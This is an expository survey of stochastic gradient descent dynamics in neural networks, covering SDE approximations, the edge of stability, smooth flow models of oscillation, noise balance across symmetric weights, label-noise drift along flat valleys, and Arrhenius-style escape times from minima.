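It is hard to check directly whether a stochastic differential equation describes the training of a real network, because an ordinary simulation needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at a great many tiny time steps. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their algorithm draws two mini-batches at each step, with gradients g and g′, and moves against

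½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g′

with a step size of η/l. The two coefficients add up to one, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the noise variance is l times larger. Over l of these steps the weights receive the same total drift and noise as in one SGD step. Setting l = 1 gives ordinary SGD, and Li and colleagues prove that the process approaches the differential equation as l grows, without η having to shrink.

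They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with l between 1 and 32. At an ordinary setting, η = 0.8 and B = 128, the accuracy curves nearly coincided, so the equation described SGD well. It described SGD poorly when η and B were both eight times larger, at 6.4 and 1,024. The ratio η/B was unchanged, but the curves for large l converged on a different path from that of SGD.

We can use the bowl to see where to expect the change. The squared full gradient there averages h²v, and dividing it by the noise variance σ² gives a signal-to-noise ratio of ηh/(2 − ηh), which is also the relative error of the Langevin variance. At ηh = 1, this ratio is one and the true variance is twice the predicted one. Li and colleagues prove a related condition for networks with normalisation layers and weight decay, assuming that training reaches a stationary state. If the squared full gradient in that state exceeds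 the noise variance, SGD and the equation must differ by a factor of more than √2 in at least one of the squared size of the weights, the squared gradient and the noise. Using runs at small batch sizes, they could predict roughly where the linear scaling rule would break down.

Replacing the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance gave a test accuracy of 89.3%, against 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for full-batch gradient descent. Any heavy tails in the mini-batch noise made no visible difference to accuracy in this experiment. However, these tests compare accuracy curves, and very different distributions over weights can have the same accuracy. Even if SGD tracks the equation, it may not be at equilibrium, because the equation allows currents and slow drift.

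*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extends the test to Adam. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the gradient norm and total noise along the simulated paths stayed close to those of ordinary Adam.

### The edge of stability

Without mini-batch noise the temperature is zero, and the Langevin equation reduces to gradient flow, which never oscillates. But full-batch gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, and in a bowl it diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that training tends to raise the curvature to that limit.

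They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small step size, η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continually under square loss without reaching the threshold 2/η = 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold, now 200, partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss surface it would have kept rising forever, but here it came back down and continued to fall over the long run, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η.

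In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold. This is strong evidence that the step size had been limiting the sharpness.

A small enough step size avoids the oscillation, but training can then be impractically slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required η < 0.0009. With momentum of 0.9, the threshold is 3.8/η, the same limit at which the exact variance diverges. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) gives a threshold of 38/η for Adam with the same momentum setting. This threshold applies to the Hessian after Adam has rescaled the weights, and it is ten times higher because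 Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up.

Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues found less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training because confident predictions contribute little curvature. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) suggests that the loss landscape near the path may contain no flat stationary points where the weights could settle.

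### Why the oscillation stops growing

The curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place, and this limits the oscillation. Suppose the weights alternate between θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu, where u is the steepest direction and x the size of the swing. The centre θ̄ then moves against the average of the gradients at the two ends:

½[∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu)] = ∇L(θ̄) + (x²/2)∇(uᵀHu) + O(x⁴),

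with u fixed when taking the gradient on the right. The large sideways parts of the two gradients cancel. What remains is a term made of third derivatives of the loss, which pushes the centre towards places with less curvature along u.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the resulting feedback, which Damian and colleagues named self-stabilisation in 2023. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillations grow and push their centre towards flatter regions of the loss. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, progressive sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats.

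An oscillation around a fixed centre can also stop growing on its own. Regis and Chewi analyse the loss L = (S/2)θ² − (Q/4)θ⁴, whose curvature decreases away from the origin. With S = 21, Q = 1 and η = 0.1, the curvature at the origin is just above the threshold of 20. At θ = 1 the gradient is 21 − 1 = 20, so a step of 0.1 × 20 = 2 takes the weight to −1, and by symmetry the next step returns it to 1. The loss is the same at both points, and the gradient is not zero at either. Nearby starting points settle into the same two-step cycle.

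### Smooth equations for an oscillating path

Several recent models replace the zigzag with smooth motion. The central flow, from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), follows the average position. When only one direction oscillates,

dθ̄/dt = −∇L(θ̄) − (x²/2)∇S(θ̄),

where S is the sharpness. Below the threshold x is zero, and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, x² takes whatever value keeps S at 2/η. Setting dS/dt to zero gives

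x² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|².

This is positive whenever gradient flow would increase the sharpness S. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where S ≤ 2/η, and it continues to lower the loss as it moves along the boundary.

The central flow accurately predicted long training paths in experiments, but its original derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives it for a loss g + εh, where g forms a steep valley with a level floor, h tilts the floor, and ε is small. The swings take about one step, the self-stabilisation cycle about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the drift becomes the central flow.

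In Berthier's simplest example, the loss is a valley whose floor slopes downhill forever and whose walls get steeper along the way. With step size η = 0.3, the weights stop advancing along the valley where the curvature across it reaches 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7. The slope still pulls them forward there, but small oscillations between the walls push them back equally hard. The derivation is formal and does not prove that the approximation converges. It also assumes that the limiting path stays within the stable region, and Berthier notes artificial losses for which this fails.

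Rod Flow and Edge Flow keep track of the size of the swings instead of solving for it. Rod Flow treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and extent. Edge Flow follows a centre, a direction and a size x, which obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

| Model | What holds the sharpness near 2/η | Where it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | A constraint in the equations | Averages away the spikes and cycles at the onset; costly to compute; less accurate at high η and with cross-entropy; may fail with ReLU units |
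| Rod Flow, original version | Feedback from the swings | The turbulent onset of the edge of stability |
| Edge Flow | Feedback from the swings | Follows one direction of oscillation; its derivation doesn't cover quadratic losses |

Marion tested Edge Flow on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, and it reproduced the loss spikes and the first oscillations of the sharpness. Its simplest form takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Edge Flow has to start from a small nonzero x, which stands in for the tiny errors that set off the instability in practice.

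In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), the inventors of Rod Flow correct an error in its equations, after which it follows gradient descent through the onset as well. They derive both Rod Flow and the central flow from a function that Litman introduced earlier in 2026:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − |θ − θ′|²/(2η).

Its gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent rests at a point (θ = θ′) or alternates between two points. Rod Flow averages over only the individual swings, while the central flow also averages over the self-stabilisation cycle. Regis and Chewi extend both flows to momentum and Adam. None of these models includes mini-batch noise.

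### The edge with mini-batches

In mini-batch training, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues report that its trajectory depends strongly on the step and batch sizes, and cite earlier measurements in which larger steps and smaller batches kept it lower.

A bowl whose curvature varies between mini-batches suggests why. If the curvature has mean h and variance s², a step multiplies the squared weight by (1 − ηh)² + η²s² on average, before the additive noise. This is below one only if

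h + s²/h < 2/η.

The variance s² is proportional to 1/B, so smaller batches lower the highest average curvature at which the weights have finite variance. The heavy-tailed example from the section on noise had η = 1 and curvatures of 0.5 or 2.5, so h = 1.5 and s² = 1. The left side is then 2.17, so the variance of the weights is infinite even though the average curvature is below 2.

In 2024 Andreyev and Beneventano called the corresponding regime in networks the edge of stochastic stability. They found that the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches, hovers around 2/η. The sharpness of the full loss is usually lower. As batches grow, sampling noise fades and the behaviour approaches the full-batch case.

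### A higher learning rate can reduce fluctuations

In a fixed bowl, raising η always increases the fluctuations, which is why η looks like a temperature. In a network, η also influences which part of the landscape training reaches. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet at different constant learning rates, the lower rates produced larger full gradients, stronger gradient noise and greater sharpness. This is consistent with the results for the small transformer of Ziyin and colleagues, whose updates fluctuated less after a fivefold increase in the learning rate.

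The exact variance shows how this can happen. Suppose that the noise variance is proportional to curvature, σ² = ah. The mean squared mini-batch gradient is then

σ² + h²v = 2ah/(2 − ηh).

Raising η in the same bowl increases the mean squared gradient. But if raising η fivefold moves training to a region with a fifth of the curvature, ηh stays the same and the mean squared gradient falls to a fifth. The variance of the weights, ηa/(2 − ηh), still rises fivefold, so whether the network has become "hotter" depends on whether one measures the gradient or the weights. Ziyin and colleagues cite other work in which a higher learning rate also reduced the spread of the weights.

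They object to calling η a temperature partly because it multiplies both the downhill drift and the noise, whereas heating a physical system strengthens only the kicks. They explain the drop in fluctuations with the modified loss. If each mini-batch update carries its own penalty (η/4)|g|², the average penalty is

(η/4)(|∇L|² + tr C/B),

which favours regions with little noise. They compare this to suspended particles drifting towards the cooler side of a fluid.

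The comparison is reasonable, but the formula overstates the force when batches are independent. The noise part of the penalty does not appear at order η² in the average of two successive steps, because the second batch's gradient error is unrelated to the first's. The preference for regions with less gradient noise must then come from higher-order terms or from diffusion, which carries weights out of noisier regions faster.

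### A stable loss with moving weights

Since both noise and large steps can keep the weights moving, Zhang and colleagues propose studying the distribution of the weights over time instead of their final position. They illustrate this with gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose minima have curvature 100, so the threshold is η = 0.02. At η = 0.01 the weights come to rest. At η = 0.04 they eventually jump among a few points, and neither the loss nor the gradient settles. But the fraction of time spent at each point converges, as do the long-run averages of the loss and gradient norm.

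Their theorem for networks relies on the distribution that gives probability 1/n to each of the first n positions the weights have visited. One more step of training shifts this list of positions by one place, dropping the first and adding a new one at the end. For large n this hardly changes the distribution, which is therefore nearly stationary. Mini-batch noise adds a random error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Weight decay keeps the weights within a bounded region if they start close enough to the origin. Together, these facts give the result from the first section, that the average change in loss per step tends to zero.

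This is a weak form of stationarity. Zhang and colleagues cite a smooth deterministic system, due to Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, in which time averages never converge. For a continuous update on a bounded region, they can guarantee only that the averages approach a stationary distribution along some sequence of ever longer times. The theorem also doesn't determine how low the loss gets. In their ImageNet runs, the noise level was still changing when the loss had settled, so those runs were probably not stationary.

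They also prove that cutting the learning rate can lower a loss that has stopped falling. If the average loss is constant at learning rate η, then to leading order, as in Yaida's second relation, the downhill gain η⟨|∇L|²⟩ equals the loss from overshooting, which is proportional to η². Switching to a smaller rate η′ changes the average loss at the next step by

−η′(1 − η′/η)⟨|∇L|²⟩,

which is negative as long as the gradient isn't zero. The result covers only the first step after the cut. Over longer times the sharpness may rise, as it did for Cohen and colleagues.

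### What can settle in the learned function

The network's behaviour might stabilise even if its weights never do. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* assumes that the long-run average loss on any example is the same for almost every starting point. This is a much weaker requirement than a single stationary distribution over weights, because many settings of the weights can compute the same function.

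The evidence comes from four VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights, at η = 0.01, B = 128 and momentum of 0.9. The second-layer weights followed different paths, but test accuracy came to fluctuate within the same range in all four runs. This supports the idea that accuracy eventually stops depending on the initial weights. It doesn't establish the full assumption, since two networks can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different images. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Bhojanapalli and others in which accuracy was fairly stable between runs but predictions on individual images varied widely. Those predictions came from single trained networks, however, and long-run averages might vary less.

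If the assumption holds, one can analyse generalisation without a final set of weights by replacing one training example and measuring how much the long-run average losses change. The smaller the change, the closer the average loss on new examples must be to the average loss on the training set. A higher learning rate may make the assumption more plausible by merging the separate ponds of probability that Yaida described.

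## Flat valleys, symmetries and zero training loss

The bowl in most of these calculations has a single lowest point, but a large network usually has a continuous set of equally good minima. If each of N training examples has one target number, a perfect fit imposes N equations on d weights. Where these equations are independent, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d − N, as Li, Wang and Arora (2021) point out in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, the weights of a perfectly fitted network could move in 9.95 million independent directions without changing any training output.

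Symmetries create flat directions even where the fit is imperfect. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive factor a and its outgoing weights by 1/a therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Huang and Deng attribute connected valleys both to this rescaling and to the fact that hidden units can be reordered. But reordering is a discrete change, so on its own it only produces separate copies of a minimum.

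There is good evidence that the copies are still connected. Huang and Deng describe how researchers joined separately trained networks by curved paths of almost zero loss, even where the straight line between them crossed a high barrier. They also cite Nguyen's proof that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, the region with loss below any given level is connected and extends infinitely far.

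### Boltzmann distributions that cannot be normalised

An endless valley can make the constant Z in the Boltzmann formula infinite. The simplest example has two weights whose product is the output:

L(u, w) = ½(uw − 1)².

Its minima lie on the hyperbola uw = 1. Writing s = uw turns the area element du dw into ds du/|u|, so for positive u

Z = ∫ e^(−(s−1)²/(2T)) ds × ∫ du/u.

The first integral is finite, but the second diverges at both ends. The valley gets narrower as it runs outwards, but too slowly for its total area to be finite. The rescaling symmetry of any ReLU unit causes the same problem, so a ReLU network has no Boltzmann distribution at any temperature without some other restriction on the weights.

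Weight decay makes Z finite, but the distribution can still spread far along the valley. With a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + w²), T = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, it extends to points where one weight is about 200 times the other.

### How noise balances two weights

Let g be the derivative of the mini-batch loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, the gradient is gw for u and gu for w. One SGD step therefore multiplies u + w by (1 − ηg) and u − w by (1 + ηg), and the product of the two changes as

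u² − w² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²).

This holds exactly for any batch and any step size. The sign of g doesn't matter, so the effects of successive batches accumulate instead of cancelling.

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance u² − w². Gradient descent with step size η takes about 1/η steps per unit of flow time, and each step changes the imbalance by a fraction of order η², so the total change vanishes as η goes to zero. From u = 2 and w = 0.1, the flow ends near u = 2.06 and w = 0.49. The point u = w = 1 fits equally well, but the flow can't reach it from that starting point.

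Under the Langevin equation, each weight receives its own independent random kicks. The downhill drift still cancels in u² − w², but the kicks increase that quantity's variance at a rate of 8T(u² + w²). The weights settle in the direction across the valley but keep diffusing along it.

Each SGD step updates both weights using the same number g. If η = 0.1 and the typical size of g is 1, each step removes about 1% of the imbalance between the weights, and less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. Halving η makes the imbalance shrink about four times more slowly but doesn't change the result. As long as the noise persists, the weights approach u = w or u = −w, so their long-run distribution lies on a line instead of filling the plane.

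Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, simulated all three processes and found this contrast. They also prove a more general version, the law of balance, for the stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD. Let u and w now be vectors of weights, such as the outgoing and incoming weights of a ReLU unit, whose rescaling by a and 1/a leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Then

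d(|u|² − |w|²)/dt = (η/B)(tr C_u − tr C_w),

where C_u and C_w are the single-example gradient covariances for the two groups of weights. The symmetry makes both the average gradient and the random kicks cancel to first order. What remains is the tendency of random kicks to lengthen a vector. If u is short and w is long, the gradient for u is larger, so u receives stronger kicks and grows relative to w.

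The law therefore balances the gradient noise of the two groups, which doesn't always make their lengths equal. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to copy 20 random inputs from noisy targets. The noise terms of its two layers balanced, but the lengths of the weight vectors became only roughly equal. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the argument to a wider class of symmetries and suggests that SGD, unlike gradient descent, may reach solutions that don't depend on initialisation.

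### Exact distributions and a collapse to zero

Once the weights are balanced, the two-weight model has only one variable left, and Ziyin and colleagues can solve for its stationary distribution. Their loss on an example is (uwx − y)², without the factor of ½. In the continuous approximation, the distribution has a transition that depends on η/B.

The behaviour near zero shows where this transition comes from. On the line u = w, a small weight grows at each step by a factor of 1 + 2ηm, where m is the mini-batch average of xy. Over many steps, the average logarithm of this factor determines whether a typical run grows or shrinks. For small η, this average is about

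2η[⟨xy⟩ − (η/B) Var(xy)].

If η/B exceeds ⟨xy⟩/Var(xy), almost every run shrinks towards zero, even though the mean weight over all runs grows. (The formula leaves out a correction that matters when η itself is large.)

Suppose that y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent standard Gaussians. The best fit is uw = 1, and the critical value is 1/3. Their formula for the density then gives four regimes:

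| η/B | Stationary distribution of uw |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | One peak, slightly below 1 when η/B is small |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | A peak away from zero, plus a density that becomes infinite at zero |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | Only the rise towards zero |
| Above 0.33 | All the probability at zero |

At u = w = 0 the gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD stops there, even though the point is a saddle, not a minimum. The fluctuations shrink as η/B approaches the threshold from below.

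For η/B below 1/3, weights that start at zero stay there, and weights that start elsewhere can settle into the spread-out distribution. Any mixture of the two is also stationary, so the process is not ergodic: different starting points can have different long-run averages. A wider version of the model sums several products uᵢwᵢ. Since g is the same for all of them, every step multiplies each uᵢ + wᵢ by the same factor, and the ratios between these sums never change. Ziyin and colleagues find that the ratios between the products stay fixed in the balanced two-layer model, whereas the nonzero products become equal in deeper versions. In the two-layer version, the noise removes the imbalance between uᵢ and wᵢ, so the initial ratios between the sums determine how much each pair contributes.

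They also use the model to explain why the loss stays finite at the edge of stability. In the model, the distribution of uw falls off as (uw)^(−7/2), which is fast enough to keep its variance, and therefore the loss, finite at any η/B. But this argument is weak, because a continuous equation has no instability at a curvature of 2/η and so can't show what prevents discrete steps from diverging there.

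### Rest at a perfect fit

The law of balance requires persistent gradient noise, which the noisy labels provide in these examples. But an overparameterised network can fit every example, and under square loss the gradient is then zero on every mini-batch. The noise shrinks as the errors do, and SGD with small enough steps can converge to a point.

In the model ½(uw − 1)², starting from u = 2 and w = 0.1 at η = 0.1, the squares of the error g = uw − 1 sum to only about 1 over the whole run. The weights lose just 1% of their imbalance, u² − w², before reaching a perfect fit, so which minimum they reach depends almost entirely on where they started.

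*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives a similar result for networks without nonlinear units, assuming that the weights of successive layers are aligned and balanced. The noise along each feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, then fades. The stationary distribution is the single point that gradient flow reaches, unless there is label noise, which makes it approximately a Boltzmann distribution.

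SGD can converge to a minimum even when the average squared distance from it, taken across runs, keeps growing. This happens in the earlier example, where each step multiplies a weight by 0.5 or −1.5, if the small additive kick is removed. The weight shrinks to zero in almost every run, but it grows so much in rare runs that the variance increases by a quarter at each step. By contrast, when a network is trained with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, its weights keep moving, but more and more slowly.

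### How label noise moves the weights along a valley

Adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step prevents SGD from stopping at a perfect fit. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) analysed this in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They point out that it is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains each example twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ, so no network can fit both copies.

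At a perfect fit to the original labels, the gradient on example i is δ∇fᵢ with a random sign, where fᵢ is the network's output for that example. Under the loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², the noise covariance is therefore

C = δ² (1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ = δ²H.

Here the noise is exactly proportional to the curvature. It acts only across the valley, because the outputs don't change along the valley. For small steps, the displacement ξ across the valley settles into a distribution with variance ηδ²/(2B) in every steep direction.

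These fluctuations average to zero, but their effect on the gradient doesn't. Expanding the gradient around a point θ on the valley floor gives

⟨∇L(θ + ξ)⟩ ≈ ½∇⟨ξᵀHξ⟩ = (ηδ²/4B) ∇tr H,

with the distribution of ξ held fixed while taking the derivative. An SGD step multiplies this by −η, so the weights drift along the valley by

−(η²δ²/4B) ∇tr H

per step, where only the component along the valley counts. The steep walls resist motion in other directions. The drift therefore carries the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The same third-derivative effect limits the swings at the edge of stability, but here noise causes the sideways motion instead of an instability.

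In the two-weight model, tr H = u² + w² on the valley floor. If both weights are positive, this is smallest at u = w. Under the drift formula with B = 1, the imbalance u² − w² shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step, which matches the exact multiplication rule to leading order. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the imbalance falls by a factor of e roughly every 350 steps.

The fluctuations across the valley take about 1/η steps to settle, while the drift along it takes about 1/η². At η = 0.01, these are about 100 and 10,000 steps if the curvature and noise are of order one. During most of the drift, the network is in local equilibrium across the valley but far from stationary along it. Blanc and colleagues' analysis covers only about 1/η^1.6 steps, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to general noise covariances and to about 1/η² steps, which is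 long enough to follow substantial motion along the valley. They prove their result in the limit as η goes to zero, assuming that the valley is smooth and has the same number of steep directions everywhere.

With isotropic noise, they find that the weights diffuse along the valley and are pulled towards its wider parts, which the Boltzmann distribution also favours. In the two-weight model the pull is towards u = w, but it is too weak to confine the weights, so Z is infinite.

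### What label noise changes in trained networks

The drift affects how well a model predicts new data. Li and colleagues prove this for a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, when each coefficient is the difference between two squared weights. The valley contains every set of coefficients that fits the training data, and within it the drift moves SGD towards sets with few nonzero coefficients. From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise can therefore recover the correct coefficients from about κ ln d examples, while gradient descent started from very large weights needs a number proportional to d.

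Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. Five random starts without label noise produced five visibly different curves through the points, while ten starts with label noise produced simple, similar ones. They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise, but only the version with label noise went on to recover the matrix, over a much longer time proportional to 1/η². This is good evidence for two separate timescales, and it shows that the learned function can change a lot while the training loss stays flat.

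Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) tested label noise on a larger network in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They started a ResNet18 at two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%, and trained it from each with batches of 256 images, flipping labels with probability 0.2. From the 76% solution, the network reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the 48% solution it came within 1%. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell.

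The experiment shows that label noise can move a network away from a perfect fit that generalises poorly, but it doesn't separate the effect of the drift from other effects. Flipping labels also changes the average loss by penalising overconfident predictions, so the weights would move even without fluctuations. ResNet18 also has normalisation layers, so the curvature can fall simply because the weights grow.

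Damian and colleagues also extend the theory to larger steps by using the exact variance in a bowl instead of the Langevin value. For square loss, the averaged motion then follows the gradient of

L(θ) − (δ²/2B) tr log(1 − ηH/2).

In a direction with ηh = 1, the penalty is 39% larger than the small-step formula predicts, and at ηh = 1.9 it is about three times larger. SGD with label noise provably comes close to a stationary point of this modified loss within a bounded number of steps, but the proof doesn't show that it stays there or that the weights reach a stationary distribution.

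For other kinds of noise, the drift along the valley may not move downhill on any function. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever. A network can therefore keep circulating along a valley even when its fluctuations across the valley have settled.

### Where valleys cross

Li and colleagues assume a smooth valley, which excludes points where flat regions meet. For example, if the target in the two-weight model is zero instead of one, the minima form two crossing lines, u = 0 and w = 0. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies the low-temperature limit of Langevin motion on such sets.

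Take L = u²w², and start on the line w = 0. The curvature across this line is 2u², so the valley widens as u approaches zero. At low temperature, after rescaling time so that the diffusion along the line stays visible, the motion becomes approximately

du = −(1/u) dt + √2 dW.

The pull towards the crossing becomes infinitely strong as u approaches zero. Here u² has no average drift, but it fluctuates until it reaches zero, where the limiting motion stops. With L = u⁴w², the weights also move along w = 0 to the crossing, but then continue along u = 0, where the valley is flatter.

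Larsson derives a similar result for a large class of smooth losses. He ranks parts of the zero-loss set by how slowly the volume of low-loss weights around them shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The learning coefficient measures this rate. The limiting motion on each part can end only by leaving the region under study or reaching a more degenerate part. Weight decay adds a pull towards the origin. Larsson doesn't prove that the Langevin paths converge to this limit, or that the motions on the separate parts can be joined into one process. The result also requires isotropic noise and a real-analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

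On the same landscape, SGD can stop on the valley floor because every example's gradient vanishes there. With a target of zero and small steps, SGD that starts at u = 2 and w = 0.1 stops near u = 2 and w = 0, whereas Langevin noise would keep moving the weights towards the crossing. Even a run that starts with u = w, and so heads straight for the crossing, slows down because the gradient shrinks as u³. With the loss ½(uw)² and η = 0.1, u is still about 0.02 after 10,000 steps.

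Corlouer and Mace study this effect in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, in toy landscapes with only a few weights. The paper on deep linear networks cites their finding that SGD, unlike Langevin dynamics or a Bayesian learner, slows down along degenerate directions and can get stuck there. SGD may stop at a degenerate point because its gradient and noise both vanish there, so ending up at one is weak evidence that SGD has sampled a Boltzmann distribution.

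SGD can also slow down at a saddle where the loss is still high. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) distinguishes ordinary saddles, from which small displacements grow exponentially, from degenerate ones, where the slope is too weak for exponential growth. Suppose the output is a product of equal weights, each starting at 0.01, and the target is 1. Gradient flow meets no barrier with either two or three weights. Two weights take about 5 units of time to approach the target, but three take about 100, because their growth rate is initially proportional to their size squared.

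*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) describes late training in larger models as diffusion through a porous medium, in which the degeneracy of the landscape limits where the weights can go. The paper reports supporting experiments on several models and data sets. In this theory, SGD reaches a local steady state that depends on both the loss and which low-loss regions the weights can reach.

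## Barriers, ageing and the time needed to equilibrate

A stationary distribution can exist even if no training run lasts long enough to reach it. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves that the stochastic differential equation for SGD has at least one stationary distribution under fairly mild conditions: the noise stays bounded and varies smoothly with the weights, and the loss pushes the weights back strongly enough when they are far from the origin. The theorem does not show how many such distributions there are or whether the weights approach any of them. If every step also adds a little isotropic Gaussian noise, the weights provably converge to a unique distribution, but the proof gives no rate.

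They also analyse the start of training. When η/B is small, the slope dominates at first, and most of the probability gathers around the local minimum downhill from the starting point. The time this takes grows only as the logarithm of B/η. Escaping that minimum depends on the noise and can take far longer.

### The Arrhenius estimate

Consider the Langevin equation in one dimension, with a valley whose minimum is at a and a barrier of height ΔL whose top is at b. At low temperature, probability leaks over the barrier so slowly that the current J is almost the same everywhere between the two points. The current can be written as

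J = −T e^(−L/T) d/dθ [p e^(L/T)].

Multiplying by e^(L/T) and integrating from a to a point beyond the barrier, where p is close to zero, gives

J ∫ e^(L/T) dθ = T p(a) e^(L(a)/T).

Inside the valley the distribution is nearly Boltzmann, so the probability there is p(a) e^(L(a)/T) ∫ e^(−L/T) dθ. The average escape time is this probability divided by the current. Approximating the valley and the barrier top by parabolas with curvatures h_a and h_b gives

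τ ≈ (2π/√(h_a|h_b|)) e^(ΔL/T).

This is Kramers' formula, and the exponential in it is the Arrhenius law of chemistry. Curvature affects only the factor in front of the exponential. The weights stay twice as long in a valley with a quarter of the curvature, which is why the Boltzmann distribution gives that valley twice the probability.

Escape time is extremely sensitive to temperature. For a barrier of 1, ignoring the factor in front of the exponential, escape takes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 units of time at T = 0.1 and e²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁸ at T = 0.05. In SGD, halving the learning rate halves the temperature and doubles the number of steps per unit of time. If η = 0.1 corresponds to T = 0.1, escape takes about 220,000 steps, and at η = 0.05 it takes about ten billion. For comparison, training on ImageNet for 300 epochs at a batch size of 256 takes about 1.5 million steps.

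Rigorous bounds that allow for uneven noise are much looser. With the loss ½θ² at T = 0.1, the weight takes about 6,500 units of time on average to climb from the minimum to a loss of 1. Barbieri and colleagues bound this time between 10 and about 44,000 units. Their lower bound is essentially the time needed to diffuse that far on a flat loss surface. Their upper bound requires noise in at least one direction, because without noise the weights never escape.

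### Barriers when the noise depends on the loss

The Arrhenius law assumes a constant temperature, but under square loss the noise near a minimum has a covariance of about 2L·H/B, so it grows with the loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, work out how this changes the escape rate. Along a direction of curvature h, the local temperature is T(θ) = ηhL(θ)/B, and the weights get hotter as they climb. The exponent ΔL/T then becomes a sum over small increases in loss, each divided by the temperature at that height:

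∫ dL/T = (B/(ηh)) ∫ dL/L = (B/(ηh)) log(L_s/L*),

where L* is the loss at the minimum and L_s the loss at the saddle. The logarithm of the loss has replaced the loss itself. Mori and colleagues reach the same result by changing the clock, so that time runs faster where the loss is higher. On the new clock, the noise has constant strength and the weights slide down log L.

Their full escape rate is

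(√(h*|h_s|)/(2π)) (L_s/L*)^(−(B/(ηh*) + 1 − n/2)),

where h* and h_s are the curvatures along the escape path at the minimum and the saddle, and n is the number of steep directions. Take B/(ηh*) = 10 and n = 2, so that the exponent is −10. Climbing from a loss of 1 to a loss of 2 then slows escape by a factor of 2¹⁰, about a thousand. Climbing the same height from 0.01 to 1.01 slows it by 101¹⁰, about 10²⁰. At a perfect fit the escape time is infinite, as it should be, since there is no noise to start the climb.

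The rate is a power law in the ratio of the losses, but it still depends exponentially on B/η, so lowering the learning rate makes barriers impassable almost as quickly as the Arrhenius law predicts. If the number of steep directions exceeds 2(B/(ηh*) + 1), which is 22 in the example, the weights can no longer stay in the minimum.

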